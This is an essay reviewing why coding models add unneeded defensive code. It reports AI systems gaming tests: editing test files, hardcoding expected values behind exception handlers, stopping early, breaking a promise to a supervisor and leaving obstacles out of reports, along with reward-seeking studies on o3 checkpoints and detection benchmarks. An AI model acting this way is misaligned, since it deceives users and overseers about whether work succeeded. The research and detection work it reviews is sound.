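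Developers sometimes add a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour, which could hold back a weak push towards defensive code. Neither *ExecCritic* nor Mohsin and colleagues use this penalty. *CodeMidas* keeps only the tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail. This discards tasks where every attempt passes, on which guards could make no difference.

The push towards guards is strongest when about half the attempts already contain one, and it weakens as that share approaches zero or 100%. If a model never wrote guards, the reward would have none to reinforce, so training on tests can amplify the habit, but something earlier has to start it.

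Training can make guards more common even when they do not help code pass tests. Suppose a model sometimes begins by planning to work carefully, and this plan leads to both more correct code and more guards. Training reinforces the plan because the resulting programs pass more often, so guards become more common too, even though removing them would not change the programs' scores. A study that found more guards after training would therefore not show that the guards had helped programs pass.

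Coding models pick up habits that nobody asked for. While training Composer 2, Cursor's researchers noticed the model sometimes writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and at other times ignoring every tool except the terminal. They added rewards to discourage these behaviours as they appeared. A few extra guards in each patch are harder to spot than long comments and could go unnoticed for much longer.

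### What the argument predicts

A reward for passing tests favours silent fallbacks most, because they let the program return something after a failure, which is enough to pass a loose test. In Goedecke's wiki example, a test might check that every page belongs to a group. If the Louvain code crashes, the alphabetical grouping still passes. The reward favours swallowed exceptions in fewer cases, mainly where the failing operation is a side task such as sending a receipt.

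By the same argument, a reward for passing tests should also favour guards that hide errors over guards that report them. A check that raises a clear error usually scores the same as a crash, because the test fails either way. When a test requires an exception, the plain program may raise a suitable one without a guard. Tests therefore do little to encourage the kind of error handling that Shore recommended.

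A truly redundant guard never changes a result, so it can't directly increase the reward. But training can reinforce a general habit of checking, because some checks do help code pass tests, and that habit can produce redundant guards too. If the habit were a reasonable response to uncertainty, it should mostly disappear once the model has evidence that the failure can't happen. In ParanoiaEval, such evidence lowered the rate of guards and similar precautions by only nine percentage points. This explanation fits that result only if training produces a habit that is fairly insensitive to such evidence, or if the agents often missed the evidence.

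A reward for passing tests does not favour needless indirection. The shop's `PriceFormatterFactory` produces the same text as the one-line function, so every test of the output gives both the same result. The extra classes add more places for mistakes, and a length penalty would lower the reward for writing them. If agents do write too many factories and wrappers, they must have learned to do so from something other than the test reward, such as the human code they were first trained on.

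## Other explanations and the experiments that test them

Companies train a coding model in stages. They first train a base model to predict text, including a great deal of code by human programmers. They then fine-tune it on example answers, usually train it on people's ratings of its answers, and train it on tasks with tests. Finally, the product that runs the model adds its own instructions. Unneeded defensive code could come from any of these stages or from the instructions, and it would look much the same in each case. The explanations differ mainly in when the habit should appear and what should make it go away.

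### Imitation of human code

A base model continues a program the way similar programs in its training text continue. *Exceptions as control flow*, a page in the documentation of the software project Dazzle, attributes defensive code to that text. It mentions Stack Overflow answers that silence an error with `except: pass`, and tutorials that recommend a `try` block "for safety". The page gives no counts, but its premise is believable, since about a third of the exception handlers in Java projects on GitHub ignore the exception or only record it.

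The page also lists a pattern that a reward for passing tests can't explain:

```python
try:
    discount = order["discount"]
except KeyError:
    discount = 0
```

For an ordinary Python dictionary, `order.get("discount", 0)` does the same thing in one line. Both versions pass the same tests, so the reward doesn't favor the longer one. If models often write the longer version anyway, they probably learned it from code written by people.

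Imitation is a weaker explanation for why models differ so much. In the bug-repair experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had an average excess edit distance of 0.278 without extended reasoning, compared with 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models showed no such decline, with 0.310 for GPT-4.1, 0.397 for GPT-5 and 0.299 for GPT-5.5. Both companies presumably train on much the same public code, so much of the difference must come from what they do afterwards.

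The Claude figures also fit poorly with the simplest version of the test-reward explanation, because training on automatically checked rewards expanded greatly in 2025, yet Claude's excess edits shrank. But Anthropic may have added something to discourage large edits, and excess edit distance includes every kind of rewriting, not only guards.

### Raters and longer answers

A rater who chooses the better of two programs by reading them, without running them, may take input checks as a sign of care. Training on these choices would then make such checks more common.

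This explanation predicts somewhat different code. Tests mostly reward guards that hide an error, but a rater might like a clear error message at least as much. Zhu and colleagues used a single label for added "broad validation, checks, or fallbacks", which doesn't separate code that hides errors from code that reports them. Sorting the same repairs by that distinction would be an easy way to compare the explanations.

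The available evidence about raters, however, suggests that they prefer code without unnecessary precautions. Developers in the ParanoiaEval study were less satisfied with work that contained an unnecessary precaution, though they had seen the fact that made it unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues asked three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, to compare 100 pairs of repairs that passed the tests. Where the developers reached a majority verdict, they found the repair with less excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. But these questions were about reviewing a change to existing code. A rater looking at a new function has no original to compare it with, and may judge it by how thorough it looks.

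Training can also favour length itself. Singhal and colleagues, whose work Kadam reviewed, found that when developers train models on human preferences, much of the gain in reward comes from longer answers. They traced this to the reward model, a network trained to predict what raters will prefer.

Kadam also describes a length bias in GRPO, the usual method for training on test results. The standard formula divides an attempt's advantage by its number of tokens. A failed attempt with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.0005 per token if it is 2,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones, and answers grow longer, especially wrong ones.

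Most of an agent's tokens are reasoning and commands, so its answers can get longer without the final program growing. Kadam points out that nobody had directly studied how either bias affects code quality, and knew of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code. If length bias were the main cause, comments and documentation should increase along with guards. This fits the finding that most of the extra material in agents' patches is tests and documentation, but it fits less well with the median agent changing slightly fewer lines of actual code than the developer did.

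### Caution and instructions

It is reasonable for a model to check a function's inputs when it can't see where they come from. Some of the results from Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. Excess edits were especially large for bugs in list slices (0.353) and list indexing (0.244). The slice bugs weren't hard to fix, since models repaired 87.4% of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-token bug of this kind can look like a sign of missing checks or unsafe indexing. An off-by-one index is some evidence that the program handles its data carelessly.

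If models add guards out of caution, showing them the facts they lack should remove the guards. In ParanoiaEval, doing this reduced defensive code only slightly, although some agents may have overlooked the relevant fact or not understood its implications.

Instructions are the easiest explanation to test, because the same model can run with and without them. Goedecke suspected that coding products contain hidden instructions that encourage fallbacks. Zhu and colleagues sent their requests through the AI companies' programming interfaces instead of through these products. They asked the models to fix the function without changing its signature or documentation, and didn't mention error handling. The models added validation anyway, so a product's hidden instructions can't be the whole explanation.

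Wording still matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues tried several requests on Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Request | Functions repaired | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and complete the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| The same, but keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
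| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The strictest request was only a few words long, yet it removed about four fifths of the excess without lowering the success rate. A similarly short line in a product's hidden instructions could therefore plausibly add a lot of excess.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Where unneeded guards should increase | What should reduce them |
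|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing tests | During training on tests, mostly as guards that hide errors | Hidden tests that require exceptions |
| Imitation | In the base model, at roughly the human rate | Cleaner code in the training text |
| Raters' preferences | During training on ratings, including guards that report errors clearly | Raters who know the rest of the program |
| Length bias | In any stage with the bias, along with comments and other additions | A corrected formula or reward model |
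| Caution | Wherever the model can't see the callers or the data | Showing it the code that rules out the failure |
| Instructions | In some products but not in others that use the same model | Removing the instruction |

The most informative experiment would give one model the same tasks at every stage of its training and count the swallowed exceptions and silent fallbacks in its code. A high count in the base model would favour imitation as the explanation, while a rise only during training on tests would be evidence against it. Even then, the model might be writing more defensive code because it had become more careful in general. To check, a developer could train two copies of the model that differ only in their hidden tests, with one set requiring exceptions where the other accepts a default. If the reward causes the habit, the copy whose tests accept defaults should write more silent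 fallbacks than the other.

The base model is a less clean starting point than it used to be, because public projects now contain a lot of AI-written code and a new base model may learn to write guards by imitating older models. A base model also continues text instead of following requests, so researchers would have to give it the start of a file, which changes the task.

These explanations can all be partly true. Training on tests can only amplify a habit the model already has, and imitation is an obvious source of that habit.

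### Testing whether style follows beliefs about the grader

Training may also produce unneeded guards by teaching a model to expect a grader, meaning an automated process that scores its work, and to write whatever it predicts will score well. Such a model could add guards even if they never helped any program pass, as long as it predicts, rightly or wrongly, that graders give guarded code higher scores.

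Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI studied this possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking if it conditions its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. In one hand-picked example, a version of OpenAI's o3 came across a grading script that looked for a particular way of parsing text, and the model added that parsing code to an unrelated program.

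Reward-seeking is normally hard to detect, because a model that serves the grader and a model that serves the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by fine-tuning them on thousands of documents set in an invented world. A language model wrote these documents, which included blog posts, memos and news articles. In one such world, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotes, while OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotes. None of the documents was supposed to show an AI model following a preference, so that the fine-tuned model couldn't just copy what it had read.

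They did this for three choices of Python style:

- list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) or ordinary loops
- double or single quotation marks
- `try`/`except` blocks that catch specific exceptions and return a fallback, or code that fails fast with an assertion or an unguarded `raise`

The last choice is close to what programmers complain about. One of the invented documents is a company style guide that makes two made-up claims: that developers around the world want AI tools to write `try`/`except` blocks, and that such code has 72% fewer test failures from unexpected crashes.

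Changing one belief at a time didn't work. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that an EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote them. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

The final method therefore always sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a certain style and that another party prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in a share $r_1$ of its answers and the second copy uses it in a share $r_2$, the contrastive gap is

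$$r_1 - r_2$$

Suppose the first copy has learned that the grader rewards `try`/`except` blocks and users dislike them, and the second copy has learned the opposite. If the first writes these blocks in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the direction the grader rewards. If the grader's and users' preferences influenced the model equally, or not at all, the gap would be about zero.

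The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a style that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move by many percentage points. In the example, that gives

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.85 + 0.41 \approx 1.25$$

The comparison covered four parties: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was the control, because it has little bearing on a coding model's work.

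To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version in all three styles, including error handling. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

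### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions.

The researchers tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks. One set has 100 short Python functions, and another has 133 programming exercises that the model solves as an agent. In a third, the model can finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and in a fourth, it writes code to resolve an ethical dilemma. The other ten also combine a small piece of code with a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify an airline's safety report. The researchers scored only the style of the code, regardless of what the model decided to do.

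Averaged over all 14 sets and all three styles, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's gap grew:

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
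| Promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises as an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is weak for the programming exercises, which most resemble ordinary work with a coding agent. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that such tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or that the models may recall the invented documents less often while programming.

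The effect extends beyond style. In a separate version, the documents were about whether the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task at any cost. The latest checkpoint broke its promise to the supervisor in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the earliest checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

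Later checkpoints might just remember the documents better, since they mentioned them more often in their reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still appeared to grow. But on each of the ten added sets of tasks, this left at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers, so this check is weak. "Grader" may also just be closer in meaning to code than "leadership" or "EU law" is. To test this, Højmark and colleagues propose setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't run that experiment. All of the evidence about change over time comes from a single training run.

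A second comparison gives better evidence about training on tests because it uses the same models with and without that training. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and the model had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python functions, the average gap for list comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the same kind of training raised the gap from 2 points to 15. The gap for defensive coding also widened in both models. But this training rewarded blatant cheating, so training with hidden tests that the model can't edit might have a smaller effect.

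The o3 checkpoints and the models that learned to cheat are research versions that customers don't use. The researchers also tried a simpler method on GPT-5.5, a released, safety-trained model, by stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. GPT-5.5 clearly leaned towards the grader when the statement was in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when it was in the user's message. In some runs it treated the statement as a test of its loyalties and deliberately chose against the grader, so the researchers prefer to change beliefs through fine-tuning.

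### Defensive coding on its own

The trend for o3 is an average over three styles, so it doesn't show that error handling changed. In gpt-oss-120b and its variants, a party that strongly influenced one style usually strongly influenced the others too. Defensive coding therefore probably contributed to the o3 trend, but each correlation between styles is based on only three pairs of parties.

Højmark and colleagues also made a measurement that is more relevant to the complaint. Before any fine-tuning on invented documents, they measured how often each o3 checkpoint chose `try`/`except` over assertions on the short Python functions. They were checking for a statistical artefact, and found that the rate was similarly close to 0% or 100% at all four checkpoints, without reaching either. If the training had steadily built a habit of catching exceptions, this rate should have risen.

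This is only modest evidence against the test-reward explanation. The earliest checkpoint had already had some training, and a rate near 100% would have had little room to rise. Also, a guard is most likely to help a program pass when an operation might fail for reasons the model can't foresee. Few of the functions involve such an operation, because they do simple things such as picking out the names that begin with A.

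In the tasks with a promise to a supervisor, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote `try`/`except`, whichever style its documents attributed to the grader. The version that Redwood Research had trained on unit tests almost never did either. That training taught the model to cheat but not to catch exceptions. However, a model that can edit the tests has little need for subtler ways to pass them, and both versions had been fine-tuned on the documents before anyone measured them.

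The study therefore shows that a model's coding style, including its error handling, can follow its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that real graders reward defensive code, because the researchers invented the graders' preferences. They also didn't measure what unmodified models believe about how graders score error handling. A model could form such a belief during its own training, if code with guards often scored highly, or it could learn one from text. Programmers have posted many claims that AI training rewards needless error handling, and those posts are somewhat like the invented documents. Whether any model has learned from them is speculation.

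### Training on correctness alone

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing the reward itself. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to repair programs in which they had planted between one and ten bugs. In one version of the experiment, the reward depended only on whether the repaired program was correct. They then tested the model on kinds of bugs it hadn't seen in training. Its successful repairs had an average excess edit distance of 0.189 and an added complexity of 0.677. Added complexity measures how far the model's repair exceeds the smallest one on a score that rises with extra branches and nesting.

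A reward that also penalised large edits gave much lower figures, 0.050 and 0.185. Rewarding correctness alone evidently leaves room for bulky repairs. It doesn't follow that it causes them, because the model may have written equally bulky repairs before it was trained. The paper gives figures for the untrained model only on a different test, with exactly one planted bug per program:

| Model | Test | Programs repaired | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
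|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | One bug | 74.5% | 0.089 | 0.425 |
| Trained on correctness only | New kinds of bugs | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Trained with an edit penalty, but with very few adjustable parameters | New kinds of bugs | 73.8% | 0.166 | 0.676 |

The second test produces larger edits in general, which may explain part of the apparent doubling of the excess between the first two rows. For example, another training method, fine-tuning the model on its own smallest successful repairs, gave an excess of 0.061 on the one-bug test and 0.107 on the test with new kinds of bugs. If the untrained model's excess grew in the same proportion, it would be about 0.16 on the second test.

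The last row suggests a similar number. That model could change very little during training, and its reward penalised large edits, so its edits were probably no larger than the untrained model's. Its excess was still 0.166, and it added almost the same complexity as the model trained on correctness alone. The untrained model's excess was therefore probably close to 0.189. This evidence is indirect, and running the untrained model on the second test would settle the question.

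Even a direct comparison would be weak evidence about large commercial training runs. Training the small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 100 steps took about three hours on eight processors. The success rates suggest that rewarding correctness didn't make the model noticeably better at repairs, so the training may not have changed its coding habits either. Earlier training could also have already taught the model to add guards.

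Two released models from DeepSeek allow a rough comparison at a larger scale. V3 and R1 share a base model, but R1 had far more reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, including code scored by tests. With the ordinary request, the excess was 0.201 for V3 and 0.232 for R1, while added complexity was lower for R1, at 0.67 compared with 0.80. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to preserve the original code, both had an excess of 0.171. V3 also had some reinforcement learning, and R1 reasons at length before it answers, so training on tests isn't the only difference between them. Still, if that training explained the whole complaint, this comparison should probably have shown a larger effect.

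Neither excess edit distance nor added complexity counts exception handlers. After training, a model could swallow twice as many exceptions and rewrite a little less elsewhere without changing either number. Researchers could find out whether rewarding correctness alone increases defensive code by labelling the small model's repairs before and after that training, as Zhu and colleagues labelled those of leading models.

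## Whether unneeded defensive code is reward hacking

Rewards for passing tests could make unneeded defensive code more common without the models cheating. AI researchers use "reward hacking" for behaviour as different as rewriting a test file and writing code that misses the point of a task. Their definitions differ on whether anyone has to be worse off, and whether related terms apply also depends on what the model believes.

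### What the definitions require

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early definition of reward hacking, in which the designer's objective allows a shortcut that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The definition doesn't require the robot to know that this is cheating.

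Amodei and colleagues treat "negative side effects" as a separate problem from reward hacking. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Unlike the robot that closes its eyes instead of cleaning, this one does its job but causes damage along the way.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two policies, or ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Let $J_1$ be a policy's average training reward and $J_2$ its average true value. The two measures are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

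$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the reward and lowers the true value. A tie in either measure doesn't count, and the definition doesn't require intent. Hackability is a property of the reward, so a reward can be hackable even if no model ever makes the switch.

Suppose a working program is worth 10, being free of clutter adds 1, and the tests catch every bug. The tests never give the worse of two programs a higher score, because a cluttered program that works (10) is worth more than a tidy one that doesn't (1). But they can give the worse of two policies a higher average score, because success rates can differ by small amounts. A policy that always writes tidy code and succeeds 50% of the time averages 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6. A policy that always adds clutter and succeeds 51% of the time averages only 5.1, yet it gets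 a higher reward because it passes the tests more often.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model can mix behaviours in any proportion, a reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or when either the reward or the true value is the same for every policy. By this standard nearly every test-based reward is hackable, so we learn little about defensive code in particular by calling a reward hackable.

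*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls that standard too restrictive and argues that reward hacking should mean falling below some threshold of true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition in symbols:

$$J_r(\pi^{*}_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $\tilde{r}$ is the imperfect one, which must correlate with $r$ under the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy $\pi^{*}_{\tilde{r}}$ scores highest on the imperfect reward. If the reference policy is the model before training on tests, unneeded defensive code alone would seldom count as hacking, because users may be better off with many more working programs even if each contains a few useless checks.

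Specification gaming is a broader term, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues place such behaviour on a spectrum with welcome surprises, such as a famous unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

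Reward-seeking, which the o3 experiments measured, requires a model to act on its beliefs about a grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore exclude the case of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. The agent gamed its reward, but it had no beliefs about a grader.

| Term | What it describes | Must the model know what it is doing? | Must someone be worse off? |
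|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 2016 definition | A solution | No | It must pervert the designer's intent |
| Hackable reward, 2022 | A reward and a true value | No | Yes, in at least one possible switch |
| Reward hacking, 2024 definition | The policy that scores best | No | Yes, compared with a reference policy |
| Specification gaming | A behaviour | No | The intended outcome must be missing |
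| Reward-seeking | A model in a given setting | It must have beliefs about a grader | No |

None of these definitions requires an intention to cheat. NIST similarly judges cheating on evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it did.

### Five cases, from cheating to clutter

The clearest case is a program that recognises the test inputs, such as the prime-number program that answers yes to 7 and 97 and no to everything else. It passes its tests without doing the job, so it fits the 2016 definition and counts as specification gaming. It also fits the formal pattern if it replaces an honest attempt that fails the tests but would have been more useful.

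An exception handler can do the same thing less openly. Suppose an agent can see a test that requires 100 dollars to convert to 92 euros:

```python
def to_euros(dollars):
    try:
        return dollars * fetch_rate("USD", "EUR")
    except Exception:
        return 92.0
```

Suppose a currency converter returns 92 euros, the answer its test expects, whenever it can't reach the exchange-rate service. The test passes even if the testing machine can't reach the service, but users get 92 euros for any sum they convert during an outage. The fallback is a hardcoded answer that looks like defensive code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists code specialised to sample inputs or expected strings as "visible-test overfitting".

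Returning the value a test expects doesn't prove that a handler is a hack, though. If the user asked for 0 when the service fails, a handler that returns 0 is correct, and a test for 0 checks the requested behavior. An agent can't copy the expected value from hidden tests, but it can guess a common default.

The third case is placeholder data. The handler could return `dollars * 0.92`, using a made-up exchange rate. This gives a believable answer for every sum, so the user is less likely to notice. Suppose a correct conversion is worth 1, an error message is worth 0, and a wrong conversion costs $c$. If the made-up rate is close enough half the time, the fallback is worth

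$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times c = \frac{1 - c}{2}$$

The fallback is better than an error message if $c$ is below 1 and worse if $c$ is above 1. It may be a sensible choice in a tourist's phone app. In a program that issues invoices, the same line would lower the true value while helping the program pass a loose test, so it can be a hack there.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that set up software projects and sometimes replace missing components with fabricated ones. Forbidding this reduced the fabrication but didn't stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small.

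The last two cases are a harmless duplicate check and an unneeded class, such as the shop's `PriceFormatterFactory`. Both make the code slightly worse without changing the reward, so neither meets the formal definition of reward hacking.

| Case | Reward hacking, 2016 definition | Formal pattern: reward up, value down | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test inputs | Yes | Yes, if an honest attempt would be more useful | Yes |
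| Handler returns the expected value | Yes, unless the user asked for that value | Yes, if the value is wrong elsewhere | Yes, unless the user asked for that value |
| Placeholder data | Yes, if it hides a failure the user would want to know about | Yes, if a wrong answer is worse than none | Yes, if real data was the point |
| Duplicate check | No | No, the reward is tied | Only if tidy code was part of the intended outcome |
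| Unneeded class | No | No, the reward is tied | Only if tidy code was part of the intended outcome |

Reward-seeking isn't in the table because it depends on why the model wrote the code, which can't be determined from the code alone. A model is reward-seeking if it adds a duplicate check because it expects graders to like checks, but not if it adds the same check because human programmers do.

### A mild hack or a by-product

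The argument that defensive code is a mild hack is based on fallbacks that turn a failed test into a pass. Developers use tests to check whether software works, and such a fallback passes the test without making the software work. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes a detector that can label a patch a hack if it adds a broad exception handler that suppresses the reported failure instead of addressing its cause. That rule covers hiding the bug the agent had to fix, but not adding an unneeded handler elsewhere in the patch.

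The argument could extend to redundant checks if it is applied to habits instead of single lines. If a general habit of adding checks raises a model's pass rate but makes its code worse overall, the habit fits the formal definition of reward hacking, although no single redundant check does.

On the opposing view, unneeded defensive code is a side effect, like the broken vase. The agent fixes the bug but makes the code worse in a way the reward doesn't measure. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot will probably knock over the vase if doing so gives it even a tiny advantage in moving the box. An agent may add a redundant guard without even that advantage, because the reward doesn't penalize it. If this counted as reward hacking, so would poor variable names and missing comments, which tests also don't check.

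The by-product view is more convincing for redundant guards and needless classes, while the hacking view is more convincing for silent fallbacks that hide a failure from a test. The difference matters because better tests can discourage these fallbacks but not the unneeded guards and classes.

### Stopping early and leaving out failures

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes another fault that is hard to classify. While training large coding agents, Yuqian Fu saw them guess which tests the evaluation would run, write a couple of easy tests and stop as soon as those passed, leaving edge cases uncovered and the real requirement unmet. Fu found that forcing the agent to keep working, or giving it better example answers, helped a lot, but the problem tended to get worse in larger and more capable models.

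Fu first thought of calling the unneeded defensive code reward hacking, but decided the agents were reward-seeking instead. They didn't rewrite tests, hardcode expected values or tamper with the reward. In Fu's view, they exploited no loophole and only catered to a grader they had imagined.

This distinction depends on a narrow meaning of "hacking". Fu also cites an example from Google DeepMind in which an agent tests only that its function returns an empty list when given one, then writes the function to always return an empty list. That counts as specification gaming, even though the agent did not change the official tests.

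Early stopping differs from unneeded defensive code in that it leaves out code the task needs. But defensive code can lead to early stopping when a silent fallback makes the agent's own easy test pass.

An agent can also leave a failure out of its final report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Such an omission is a fault in the agent's report, whereas a silent fallback is a fault in the program. If an agent replaced a missing file with placeholder data and said so, the user would know, but anyone who ran the program later might not.

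*FrogNano*'s detector records final messages that claim the tests passed when no run shows it, but it doesn't count these claims towards a verdict of hacking.

### What existing detectors would notice

Researchers have built benchmarks for reward hacking in code, but these were designed to study tricks more blatant than unneeded defensive code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy by letting them read and edit the tests in their working folder. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten.

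The benchmark classifies hardcoded answers and changes to the tests as reward hacking. A "heuristic solution", which handles many of the tests without solving the problem in general, counts as a lesser kind of misbehaviour. In one example, Claude Code tried every arrangement for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, writing in a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. This is the closest thing in the benchmark to a silent fallback.

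Claude Code with Sonnet 4 wrote heuristic solutions much more often than it cheated outright. On the 145 problems with clear instructions and fair tests, it wrote heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time and hardcoded answers 2.1% of the time. Codex with GPT-5 did each 0.7% of the time.

Hidden tests detected this behaviour poorly. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, and only seven of these were hacks. Of the other seven, three were heuristic solutions, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an edge case. Another three heuristic solutions by Claude passed the hidden tests.

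AI judges that read the problem and the finished program did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. But the whole dataset contained only 12 hacks, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges substantially less reliable on the larger projects in SWE-bench.

The benchmark has no category for swallowed exceptions. The judges had to choose between a hack, a heuristic solution and a legitimate attempt, so a correct program full of useless exception handlers would presumably count as legitimate. Contest programs also contain few operations that might fail for outside reasons, because they mostly read some input and print an answer.

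TRACE, a benchmark by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, covers 54 kinds of hack. It consists of 517 invented work sessions, 249 of them innocent, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and software engineers checked. Several of its categories come close to defensive code:

| Category in TRACE | Definition | Relation to defensive code |
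|---|---|---|
| Exception Suppression | Wraps test code in `try`/`except` to ignore failures | Covers the tests, not the program |
| Interrupt Handling | Catches system signals so that a failure doesn't spread | Similar, but for signals from the operating system |
| Dead Code Insertion | Adds unused code to appear more complete | Could cover a guard whose branch never runs |
| Error Path Skipping | Omits error handling for conditions that no test covers | The opposite fault |

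No category of reward hacking clearly covers a program that catches and ignores its own exceptions. An agent's decision to leave out an exception handler could even count as reward hacking if the tests pass without it.

The judges also made many errors on TRACE. The best, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. F1 penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. Judges were fairly good at identifying test tampering but much worse at identifying hacks they could recognise only by understanding the task's purpose.

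The judges' mistakes suggest how they would treat defensive code. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges tended to dismiss badly built solutions as mere engineering deficiencies, even when the prompt was more explicit. When judges did identify a hack, they often quoted specific evidence, including `try`/`except` blocks that silently pass. So judges can evidently notice a swallowed exception, but they may not consider it hacking.

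Comparing sessions also worked better when 90% of them were innocent than when 25% were. In training, a judge could similarly compare a group of attempts at the same task, but this may do little to help it notice an unneeded handler if most of the attempts contain the same one.

A detector also needs a rule for hacks that do no harm. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts forbidden acts, so an agent that edits the tests is hacking even if its solution is correct. A detector could instead count only wrong outcomes. For defensive code, counting acts would catch a dangerous fallback before it caused damage, but would also flag many handlers that a program needs. Counting outcomes would miss the fallback until the service the program depends on went down.

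### What hangs on the label

Whether unneeded defensive code counts as reward hacking would matter most if learning to hide errors changed how a model behaves elsewhere. Something like this has happened with overt hacks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments for coding. One hack ended the program with a success code before the tests could check anything, and another created an object that compared as equal to everything. According to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models also began to misbehave on unrelated evaluations.

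Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models that consistently learned to hack, but wider misbehaviour varied between models and tests. One of the worst models misbehaved 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague, but no more than 5.5% of the time on three other tests.

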